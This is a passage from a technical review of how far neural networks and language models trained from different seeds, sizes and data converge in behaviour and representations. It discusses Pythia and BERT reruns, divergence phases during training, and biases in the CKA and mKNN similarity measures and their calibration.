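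This doesn't show which cause has the larger effect. Huang and colleagues varied width and difficulty in separate experiments, so they didn't test whether width matters less for harder tasks. Nguyen and colleagues did vary width and the amount of data together and found that the effect of width depended on the data.

### Similar accuracy after different training histories

Differences between networks can also persist when size, final task and starting weights are the same. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) compared pairs of networks whose only planned difference was the order of their early training. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

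In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, which was the criterion for matching behaviour. Their representations still differed, with an average CKA of about 0.86 across two hidden layers, and their predictions differed on about 3.1% of images.

Longer training didn't remove the difference. Mutlu continued the shared training of five pairs for 50,000 updates, and their average CKA fell from about 0.85 after 10,000 updates to 0.81 at the end. With only five pairs, that decline could be due to chance. The difference also persisted when both networks learned all ten digits throughout but saw upright and rotated images in opposite orders.

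Despite these differences, the representations contained nearly the same information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the hidden layers of all 20 pairs. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the two networks' classifiers differed in accuracy by at most half a percentage point. With only 50, the classifiers for one training order were slightly more accurate, so the information may have been slightly easier to extract from those networks.

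But the networks had reached similar accuracy without learning the same function. After 10,000 updates, their average error rates were about 1.4% and 1.5%, and they disagreed on 2.74% of images. If these figures come from the same images, the networks could have disagreed on at most about 2.9%, the sum of their error rates, so they made almost entirely different mistakes.

The CKA scores also show that conclusions about convergence can depend heavily on the comparison. Park treats a score of about 0.85 as evidence of convergence because networks trained on one task scored much lower. Mutlu's networks scored about 0.86, but Mutlu treats this as evidence that their representations haven't converged, because the networks started with identical weights and finished with identical training. The two experiments use different networks and inputs, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and interpreting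 either score requires a baseline from the same kind of network.

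## Language models trained again from different random seeds

Training the same language model several times with different seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance. Doing this at several sizes tests whether copies of larger models are more alike. Few researchers do this, because each run costs as much as the original. *Pythia* estimates that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and trains one copy of each model instead.

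### A hundred copies of BERT

Early studies kept costs down by repeating only the last stage of training. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by training it a little further on a specific task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI, a dataset for classifying how two sentences are related. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

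On new MNLI questions, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues also tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to detect shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. As with x and x³ in the three-point example, the solutions behaved almost the same on familiar inputs but differently on unfamiliar ones.

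The copies that took the shortcut also ended up in a different region of weight space from the others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that splitting the 100 copies by HANS score gives essentially the same two groups as splitting them by the loss barriers between them.

Larger models don't necessarily vary less between fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After a correction for the limited number of test questions, the gap was wider, at 0.21 against 2.08. The study attributes the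 difference to BERT-large's unstable fine-tuning, so the comparison gives little information about which solutions the successful runs find.

None of these experiments repeated the pretraining. In 2021, Thibault Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT pretrained from different seeds, but all were the same size. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine new copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which made ten per size with the original. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the training documents were shuffled and packed together.

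### Four phases of agreement

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five of the ten seeds at each size. They gave the models the same text and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token predictions, averaged over 4,662 tokens. They repeated this at checkpoints throughout training and found four phases.

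| Phase | Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of context | Falls quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that fit the context, to some extent | Rises quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Tokens that fit a longer context | Falls in larger models, levels off in the smallest |

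The uniform phase occurs because the starting weights give every token about the same probability, and training begins with steps so small that the outputs hardly change. In the sharp-convergence phase, all the models learn the frequency of each token, which doesn't depend on the order of the training data and takes very little capacity to reproduce.

The models begin to diverge when they start to use context. A text contains many clues, and models with different seeds may learn to use them in a different order. The loss falls throughout this phase, so the models' predictions get closer to the true probabilities even as they move further from each other.

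Two models can move apart from each other while both get closer to the truth. Suppose four words are equally common overall, but only the first two can occur in a certain context, each with a probability of 0.5. Two models that have learned only the overall frequencies give each word 0.25, so their divergence from each other is zero and their divergence from the truth is 0.69. Later, one model gives the words 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, while the other gives them 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05. Each model's divergence from the truth has fallen to 0.16, but their divergence from each other has risen to 0.21.

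The cause of the slow reconvergence is less clear. It starts at about the same time as induction heads form. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Marie Curie" has already appeared in a text, an induction head raises the score of "Curie" after the next "Marie". Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilise training, but their only evidence is the coincidence in timing.

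Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which peaks around step 2,000 and then declines. Smaller updates should leave less random noise in the weights. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the rising learning rate early in training may have affected their results. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the three smallest models had the same learning rates and still differed in how closely runs from different seeds agreed.

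The same broad pattern appeared when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly reconverged, but their checkpoints start too late to show the first two phases.

### Rare words

These are averages, and agreement varied widely between words. On frequent tokens, the models kept most of the agreement they had gained early in training, but on rare tokens they diverged sharply and ended training further apart than they had started. They also agreed more on function words, such as "the" and "she", than on nouns, adjectives and verbs. Function words tend to be frequent, but a regression that included frequency, word type and model size together supported the main results.

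In a list of examples, the divergence was 0.01 for "ptions" (the end of a word the model had already begun), 0.41 for "whether" and 2.87 for the capitalised fragment "LEY". Tokens that were very easy for the trained models to predict had low divergence, but among the rest, difficulty made little difference.

These results fit the idea that data can determine a solution. A model sees a common word in many contexts, which tightly constrain its predictions. It has far fewer examples of a rare word, so its predictions depend more on chance.

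### Size or lower loss

Larger models reconverged faster across seeds. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they were at step 0, and Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that they never reach a shared solution. However, step 0 is a demanding baseline because untrained models give nearly equal probabilities to every token, so their outputs are already similar.

Lack of capacity may explain why the small models failed to reconverge. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped temporarily between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except 410 million parameters, especially in the smallest models. They link this drop to earlier work showing that a small model's hidden vectors can have too few dimensions for its output layer. But Vyas and colleagues' results on narrow networks suggest that limited capacity alone doesn't make models trained from different seeds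 disagree.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, describe a more gradual trend. They combined the predictions of several models by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to 1. Then they split each model's average excess loss, meaning its loss above that of a perfect predictor, into two parts:

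average excess loss = disagreement + excess loss of the combined model.

In the four-word example, each model's excess loss is 0.16. The combined model gives the words probabilities of about 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and its excess loss is 0.11. Combining the models removes the 0.05 due to their disagreement and leaves the 0.11 due to an error they share.

Across several families of models, disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. For one family trained on web text, making the models ten times larger reduced disagreement by about 31% and excess loss by about 44%. As models grow, they therefore approach the best possible predictions faster than they approach each other. The trend gives no sign of a particular size at which models suddenly begin to agree.

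The equation also helps to separate the effect of size from that of lower loss. Disagreement can't be greater than the average excess loss, so nearly perfect models would have to agree. Below that limit, disagreement and loss can change independently. In the sharp-divergence phase, disagreement rises while the loss falls. Late in training, the loss of the smallest Pythia models also kept falling without the models agreeing much more.

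Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide more direct evidence by varying size and training data separately in a family of small models that predict text character by character. Once the models had seen about 25 bytes of text per weight, further data changed their disagreement very little, although more data usually lowers the loss. Larger models still disagreed less, which suggests that size reduces disagreement in some way beyond lowering the loss.

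A stricter test would compare small and large models at the same loss, as Huang and colleagues did with recurrent networks. Neither Fehlauer and colleagues nor Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report this comparison. The estimate of excess loss is also uncertain, because nobody knows exactly how well a perfect model could predict text, but this doesn't affect the measured disagreement.

Like the copies of BERT, these models disagreed more on unfamiliar material. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested them on music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs, disagreement was sometimes several times higher than on ordinary text, but it still fell as the models grew.

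### Runs that go wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues also used Cohen's κ to compare the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of the questions. The Pythia models ended up with a κ of roughly 0.5, down from about 0.7 around step 1,000. The researchers suspect that agreement was higher then because all the models were choosing the same wrong answers.

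Accuracy was similar across seeds in all but two of the 50 runs. Both exceptions were models with 410 million weights, the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. Fehlauer and colleagues used one of them, seed 3, among their five seeds. It probably made the largest models look less alike, so it is unlikely to have produced the trend with size.

To find out when the two runs went wrong, van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one. They began to deviate long before their scores fell. States defined using smaller models, with only 31 million weights, also identified the two outliers, but the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training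 steps.

Failures can be more common under other training settings. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight language models trained with the same settings did clearly worse than the rest. Their perplexities, a measure of prediction error, were 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five. Including failed runs like these would exaggerate how much good solutions vary.

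### Twin networks

Changing the seed alters many things at once, so it doesn't show how small a difference is enough to change the result. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this by training an image classifier for a while, copying it and slightly changing the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed, and measured the loss barrier between them at the end.

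Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same kind of small change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to make a difference. Reordering the units didn't reduce the barriers, and twins with larger barriers between them also had less similar representations. The twins therefore seem to have learned different functions, although a better reordering might still exist.

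Language models also seem to acquire many of their differences early. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models partway, then continued training copies of each with the data in different orders. Copies that shared half of their training disagreed about 63% less than models trained separately from the start. Among separate runs, changing both the starting weights and the data order produced only about 4% more disagreement than changing the starting weights alone.

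Pretrained networks were far more stable when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned them, and it generally took a much larger change to separate the twins. But longer pretraining didn't always make them more stable. On some tasks, twins made from a MultiBERT ended up furthest apart when they started from its final checkpoint. OLMo, an open language model, also sometimes became less stable with longer pretraining.

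The twins inherit the same pretrained weights, so this stability is not evidence that large models converge when trained separately. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the wider, shallower classifier that was more stable than the standard one had a similar number of weights. Small changes at the start still separated the twins when Kwok and colleagues combined this design with a slower increase in the learning rate.

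### Representations that differ by a rotation

Language models trained from different seeds can develop similar internals even when their outputs differ. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 million weights. These heads appeared at about the same point in training for every seed, although the outputs of models this small don't reconverge across seeds.

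McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine Pythia models trained from different seeds, each with 70 million weights. He used sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden vector as a combination of a few features from a learned list. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's vectors less accurately than if it had always output their average. After McCann rotated the second model's vectors to match the first's, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its original model, explaining 85% to 99% of the variation.

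These representations would therefore count as very similar by a measure that ignores rotations, such as CKA. McCann also describes the models as computing the same function, which is too strong given how much the outputs of small Pythia models vary between seeds. A few dominant directions could also account for most of the explained variation while the representations still differ in directions that carry less of it.

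His only other test used a network with about 104,000 weights trained on matching brackets, so the results don't show whether similarity increases with size. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) covers larger Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. The number of long-lasting features varied by at most 12% between seeds, but the features themselves may differ.

### The largest repeated runs

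The most detailed evidence comes from models with at most 410 million weights, but a few groups have repeated larger runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% for a model with 3 billion weights trained from three seeds. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) covers ten models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 210 billion tokens, that differed only in their starting weights. The Delphi models, one of the families Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, include three trained from different seeds with 10²² arithmetic operations each, according to *Meta Models* (2026). Delphi's largest run used ten times as many operations but only one seed.

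All of these retrained models are small by current standards. The largest open model in Fu and colleagues' number experiments has 671 billion weights, nearly 100 times as many as the 7-billion-weight models and about 1,600 times as many as the largest PolyPythia. Frontier systems may be larger, but their developers rarely publish their sizes. There seem to be no published repeat runs of these systems.

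Predictions about models with 671 billion weights rely on extrapolation. If disagreement kept falling at the rates Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, two of them would still disagree roughly a quarter to a half as much as two models with 410 million weights.

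## Comparisons of representations across released models

Anyone can download released models and compare their representations, so these comparisons cover much larger networks than the repeated runs do. But released models differ in far more than their random seeds, and some similarity scores rise with size even when two models have nothing in common.

### Vision models and language models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, which differed in architecture, training data and objective and included one untrained network with random weights. They gave every model the same photographs of places and computed mKNN with k = 10 for each pair. They also scored each model on VTAB, a benchmark that tests how well a model's representations transfer to new visual tasks. When they grouped the models by VTAB score, models in high-scoring groups were more alike than those in low-scoring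 groups.

These groups reflect capability, not size. A low-scoring group may also contain models that are weak for reasons other than size, such as too little training or an unsuitable objective. Its members would then differ from each other even if they were all the same size.

Second, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. For each image, they counted how many of its ten nearest images had captions among the ten nearest to its own caption. For each pair of models, they reported the score of the best-matching pair of layers.

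Language models that were better at predicting web text aligned more closely with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. That is about 16 times the score expected by chance, which is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the large gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

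Some of the gap comes from the captions, which leave out much of what an image shows. The alignment rose in a further test with more detailed captions.

The vision models that aligned best with language models were CLIP models, which learn by matching images to text. Their alignment fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification. This comparison keeps the architecture and size fixed, so it shows that the training objective matters. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks, because fine-tuning also replaced an objective that uses text with one that uses only category labels.

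The choice of measure matters too. Huh and colleagues first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind, then settled on mKNN. They give a reason for preferring mKNN, but choosing a measure after seeing the results makes it easier to find a trend by chance. They also tested a hybrid of the two measures that counts only shared neighbours, and the trend between vision and language became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. But among the 78 vision models, most of the measures they tried gave similar rankings.

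### Why chance CKA rises with width

Gröger and colleagues showed that width alone can raise CKA. To see why, suppose two unrelated networks each represent each of n inputs with d independent random numbers that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A good similarity score for them would be close to zero.

CKA can be computed from the units instead of the inputs:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ ),

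where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY multiplies one unit's values in the first network by one unit's values in the second and adds up the products over all n inputs.

- **Numerator.** The sum of n unrelated products averages zero, but its square averages about n. There are d² such entries, so the numerator is about d²n.
- **Denominator.** The matrix XᵀX compares a network's units with each other. Its d diagonal entries are each about n, so their squares add up to dn². The other entries, of which there are nearly d², again have squares of about n and add d²n. The total is dn(n + d). The same holds for YᵀY, and multiplying the square roots of the two totals gives dn(n + d) again.

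Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives a chance level of about

d²n / ( dn(n + d) ) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.2 if each had 256 units, 0.5 if each had 1,024, and 0.8 if each had 4,096. When the number of units (d) is much smaller than the number of inputs (n), this chance score is close to d/n, the rate that Gröger and colleagues derive.

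Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. In a very wide random network, each input's representation is therefore similar to itself and almost equally dissimilar to every other input's. Two such networks have nearly the same table of similarities, so CKA between them is high.

The bias is less extreme in real networks because their units are correlated, so most of the variation lies in fewer directions than there are units. The number of these directions, sometimes called the effective dimension, takes the place of d. But the bias is still a concern in the comparison of vision and language, where the models had between 0.19 and 8 times as many units per layer as there were inputs.

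The bias also affects networks whose representations do share some signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a simple kind of shared signal, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows while the number of inputs stays fixed, even if the true value is much lower. In two families of released vision models, they found that the correction needed for chance rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

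Chance mKNN is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024, regardless of network width. If the inputs are independent, a wider network does not score higher on this measure.

### Why the best layer pair favours deep models

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Comparing more pairs makes a high score by chance more likely, and deeper models have more pairs. A 12-layer model has 288 pairs with a 24-layer model and 960 with an 80-layer model.

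Suppose a pair of unrelated layers has a 1% chance of scoring above some threshold. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one exceeds it would be about 10% for ten pairs, 63% for 100 pairs and nearly 100% for 1,000 pairs.

A similar argument limits how much the maximum can rise. Let M be the number of pairs, μ the average chance score and σ a measure of the scores' spread. If high scores are about as rare as in a bell curve, the chance that a given pair exceeds μ + t is at most exp(−t²/(2σ²)). The chance that at least one pair does so is at most M times this bound, which becomes small only when t is greater than about σ√(2 log M). The expected maximum therefore exceeds μ by at most an amount proportional to σ√(log M).

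Increasing the number of pairs, M, from 100 to 1,000 raises √(log M) by only about 22%. Neighbouring layers also tend to be similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M. But deep models are usually also wide, and width raises the chance score of every pair from which the maximum is taken.

### Calibrated scores

Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by measuring how high the score would be if the inputs didn't correspond. They shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, recompute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum as before. They use the same shuffle for every layer. After repeating this several hundred times, they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

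(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ.

Suppose a small model's CKA with a vision model is 0.36 and its threshold is 0.2, while a large model's CKA is 0.6 and its threshold is 0.5. Both have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the difference between their raw scores could come entirely from their size.

They applied this to 204 pairs of released models, pairing each of 12 language models from three families with each of 17 vision models from five. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' capability.

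| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Linear CKA is the version described so far. Unbiased CKA leaves out each input's similarity to itself, which removes most of the bias from width. Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Gröger and colleagues tested Procrustes on only four of the vision models because it takes longer to compute.

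They conclude that the evidence for convergence in global structure largely disappears, while the evidence for shared neighbours remains. They therefore limit their *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* to neighbours. They also tested a version of CKA that is very sensitive to the exact distances between nearby inputs, and for most pairs of models its score was no higher than chance. This suggests that different models place the same inputs close together to some extent, but usually at different distances.

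The models still have some global structure in common, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN. Calibration weakened the evidence that global similarity *increases* with capability. A correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA, although a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much.

Unbiased CKA already corrects for most of the bias from width, yet calibration still removed its entire trend, which suggests that width isn't the only problem. The search for the best layers could explain this, and it later became the main point of dispute.

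### Larger collections of images

Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 images, so they may not be very similar to the original image. If a collection contains only a few cars, both a vision model and a language model will probably group them together. In a collection with thousands of cars, the vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make. Both groupings are reasonable, but they would have few neighbours in common.

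*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. It compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, with a language model from the OpenLLaMA family.

| Neighbours counted | mKNN with 1,024 images | mKNN with 15 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The score of 0.008 means that the two models now share only about eight of every thousand neighbours. That is still far above chance, which for 15 million images is less than one in a million. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the score stayed stable as the collection grew.

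The trend with capability also depended on how many neighbours the researchers counted. Among a million images, stronger language models no longer had noticeably higher mKNN with DINOv2 at k = 10, but the trend returned when the nearest 1% of images counted as neighbours. They conclude that language and vision models share a coarse organisation, with no evidence of convergence in its finer details.

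Shi and colleagues respond that at least part of the drop comes from a change of scale. Suppose one network places inputs on a line 1,000 units long, and a second network shifts each input by a random amount of up to one unit. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, the ten nearest neighbours lie within five units, so the shifts change only some of them. With a million inputs, the ten nearest neighbours lie within 0.005 units, and the shifts replace nearly all of them. The test is much stricter, even though the relation between the networks is the same. Counting the nearest 1% of inputs instead of the nearest ten keeps the distance at five units in both cases.

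Although this explains why the score falls, the fall still reflects a real difference between image and text representations at short distances. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept much more of their similarity in the same large collections than language-vision pairs did. In terms of the example, the shifts between two language models are much smaller than those between a language model and a vision model. A single score at k = 10 can't measure the size of that difference between image and text representations.

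Shi and colleagues also conjecture that, as the collection grows without limit, mKNN with a fixed k approaches 1 if two representations agree locally up to a change of scale. They expect it to approach 0 if one representation separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. Captions could easily cause the second case, since very different photographs can have nearly the same caption. The conjecture has no proof yet.

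### Captions with more detail

Short captions might explain the lack of agreement between vision and language models, so Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. Longer captions made the models' representations more similar at first, but the similarity levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

The similarity between two vision models served as a practical ceiling for the comparison. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of inputs by their distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. The few strongest directions, which dominate CKA, seem to be the ones that images and text share.

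When each representation was rebuilt from only its strongest directions, agreement between vision and language on RSA was highest, at 0.75, with just three directions, and fell to 0.55 as the rest were added. Adding the weaker directions also made each rebuilt representation more like the full one, so they weren't just noise. Each model seems to organise the details consistently, but vision models organise them differently from language models.

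Models that receive the same kind of input agree far more. When six language models from different families were compared on captions of images from the same category, their rankings of the distances between the images had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This result is more relevant to this report's question than a score between images and text. It suggests that broadly trained language models can represent the same descriptions very similarly, even when different developers trained them. But it doesn't show whether smaller models would agree less.

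### Newer language models

If capability drives the alignment between language and vision, newer language models should continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 images. They fitted a line to the older models' results and checked whether it predicted the results of newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest older model, on at least one benchmark.

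The answer depended on the measure of capability. With tests of commonsense language understanding or text prediction, the line explained some of the variation among newer models, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, so the line did worse than predicting the average for every newer model. The newer models' alignment with DINOv2 had levelled off while their scores on these four tests kept rising.

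Removing models with extra training for following instructions or reasoning did not improve the result. Alignment also levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2. But DINOv2 stayed the same throughout, so its representation may have limited alignment, and the trend might have continued with better vision models.

The levelling-off also doesn't show that language models have stopped becoming more like each other, because their low similarity to vision models gives little information about their similarity to one another. If two language models each share two of their ten neighbours with a vision model, they could share all ten with each other, or none. If each shared eight with the vision model, they would have to share at least six with each other, but the actual scores are far lower.

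### Relations and distances

Unlike CKA, mKNN uses only nearby inputs and ignores their exact distances. Under the Aristotelian hypothesis, the two measures give different results because mKNN uses only nearby inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that ignoring distances is the more important reason.

To separate the two, the study compares *minimum spanning trees*, which join all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. In the five-image example from the first section, the tree is the same chain in both networks: cat, dog, horse, car, lorry. The tree overlap is therefore 1, although mKNN was 0.8. Moving the lorry from 15 to 1,500 changes the length of one link but not which images are linked.

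On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap rose with model size within the language-model families, even after calibration. Larger vision models also tended to score higher. Tree overlap and mKNN had a correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

The study then required the models to agree on distances as well. Each shared neighbour or link counted in full only if its length matched in both models, after adjusting for overall scale. A parameter τ, unrelated to the calibration threshold, controlled how sharply a mismatch reduced the weight of that neighbour or link. If one length was 10% longer than the other, the weight was about 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

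| Agreement required | Share of the mKNN score that remained | Share of the tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Loose (τ = 1) | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Moderate (τ = 0.1) | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Strict (τ = 0.01) | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test can only lower scores, so the more informative result is that the rise with model size also became weaker, for both neighbours and trees. Models seem to converge more in which inputs they relate than in the distances between those inputs. The strictest settings are weaker evidence, though, because there is little room for a trend when almost nothing passes the test.

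It is less certain that this convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the five-image example, such links make up all four links in the first network's tree and three of the four in the second's. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, they made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of mKNN with k = 1, which also helps explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they increase with model size.

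### How calibration can remove a real trend

Searching for the best pair of layers also creates a problem for calibration, because the highest observed score may come from one pair of layers and the highest chance scores from another. In the following example, each model has two layers that could match a layer of a vision model.

| Model | Layer | Observed CKA | Chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
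| Small | Early | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Small | Late | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Large | Early | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Large | Late | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The early layer has the highest observed score in both models, but the late layer sets the threshold for the maximum. The calibrated maximum is (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.29, for the small model and (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 for the large model, so similarity appears to fall with size. But if we calibrate the early layer by itself, its score rises from about 0.44 to 0.56.

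Shi and colleagues argue that something like this may have happened with the released models. The chance level of the maximum grows with the models' effective dimension, so it can rise with size faster than the observed score does. In the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. The researchers could predict this drop from each model's own features, without comparing the models, so the drop is little evidence of how much the models have in common.

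They then chose the layers in advance instead of taking the maximum. When they prepared the features as Huh and colleagues had, calibrated CKA still trended in the same direction as language-model size increased, at both the middle and last layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Calibration still works as a test of whether two models share anything, despite this objection. Gröger and colleagues prove that shuffling the inputs and repeating the entire search controls the rate of false positives. The problem arises when researchers use the size of the calibrated score to compare models whose chance levels differ. Fixing the layers beforehand and calibrating each pair separately seems safer for studying a trend.

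Much of the dispute also comes from researchers using tests of different strictness. Shi and colleagues call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For example, agreement on all distances is a stronger test than agreement on all neighbours. The original hypothesis, in its idealised form, predicts agreement on all distances, but its main evidence comes from the weaker test of agreement on neighbours. A rise in shared neighbours is therefore consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it.

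### Models of brain recordings

In most of these comparisons, larger models are also more capable, but models of brain activity are an exception. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and several groups have trained general-purpose models on thousands of hours of these recordings. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 of these models from five families, using recordings of six people watching a television series.

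Capability here means how accurately a simple linear method could recover standard properties of the EEG signal from a model's representations. In this small sample, the more capable models within families were more similar to models from other families, on both mKNN and CKA. The number of weights didn't consistently predict capability or similarity.

Waehner and colleagues also compared models of neighbouring sizes within each family, and found some evidence that representations become more similar as models grow. Calibrated mKNN was higher for the larger pair than for the smaller pair in every family, but CKA showed no consistent increase. They left these comparisons out of their main analysis because models in a family share their architecture, data and objective. This is an advantage for studying size, since those factors stay fixed while size changes. The main weakness is that 14 models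 provide very few such pairs.

The study also shows that the chance level of mKNN isn't always k/(n − 1). That formula assumes independent inputs, but adjacent moments in a recording are usually similar. Suppose two unrelated models each place every ten-second segment closest to the segments just before and after it. With k = 2, the models share nearly all their nearest neighbours, whatever the recording contains. Estimating the chance level by randomly shuffling the segments would destroy this pattern and give a value that is far too low.

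Waehner and colleagues therefore shifted one whole recording in time relative to the other, which keeps neighbouring moments together. The raw mKNN between one family of EEG models and DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, but the score for the shifted recordings rose at a similar rate. After subtracting the shifted score, they saw no consistent increase with size. Size can therefore inflate mKNN as well if the inputs aren't independent.

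Comparing EEG models with language models gave roughly the reverse of the results for images and text. More capable EEG models had higher CKA with language models, but mKNN, which measures shared neighbours, showed no consistent relationship with capability. This comes from one dataset and 14 models, so it may not hold more widely, but it gives a reason to doubt that models always converge on shared neighbours.

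### Why released models can't isolate size

Even a perfect similarity score couldn't show that size made two released models more alike. Suppose a developer releases a model with 1 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, and later one with 10 billion weights, trained on 3 trillion. If the second model is more similar to other large models, the cause could be its size, the additional data, the longer training or some combination. Roeder and colleagues varied width and data separately and found that each raised similarity, so all of these explanations are plausible.

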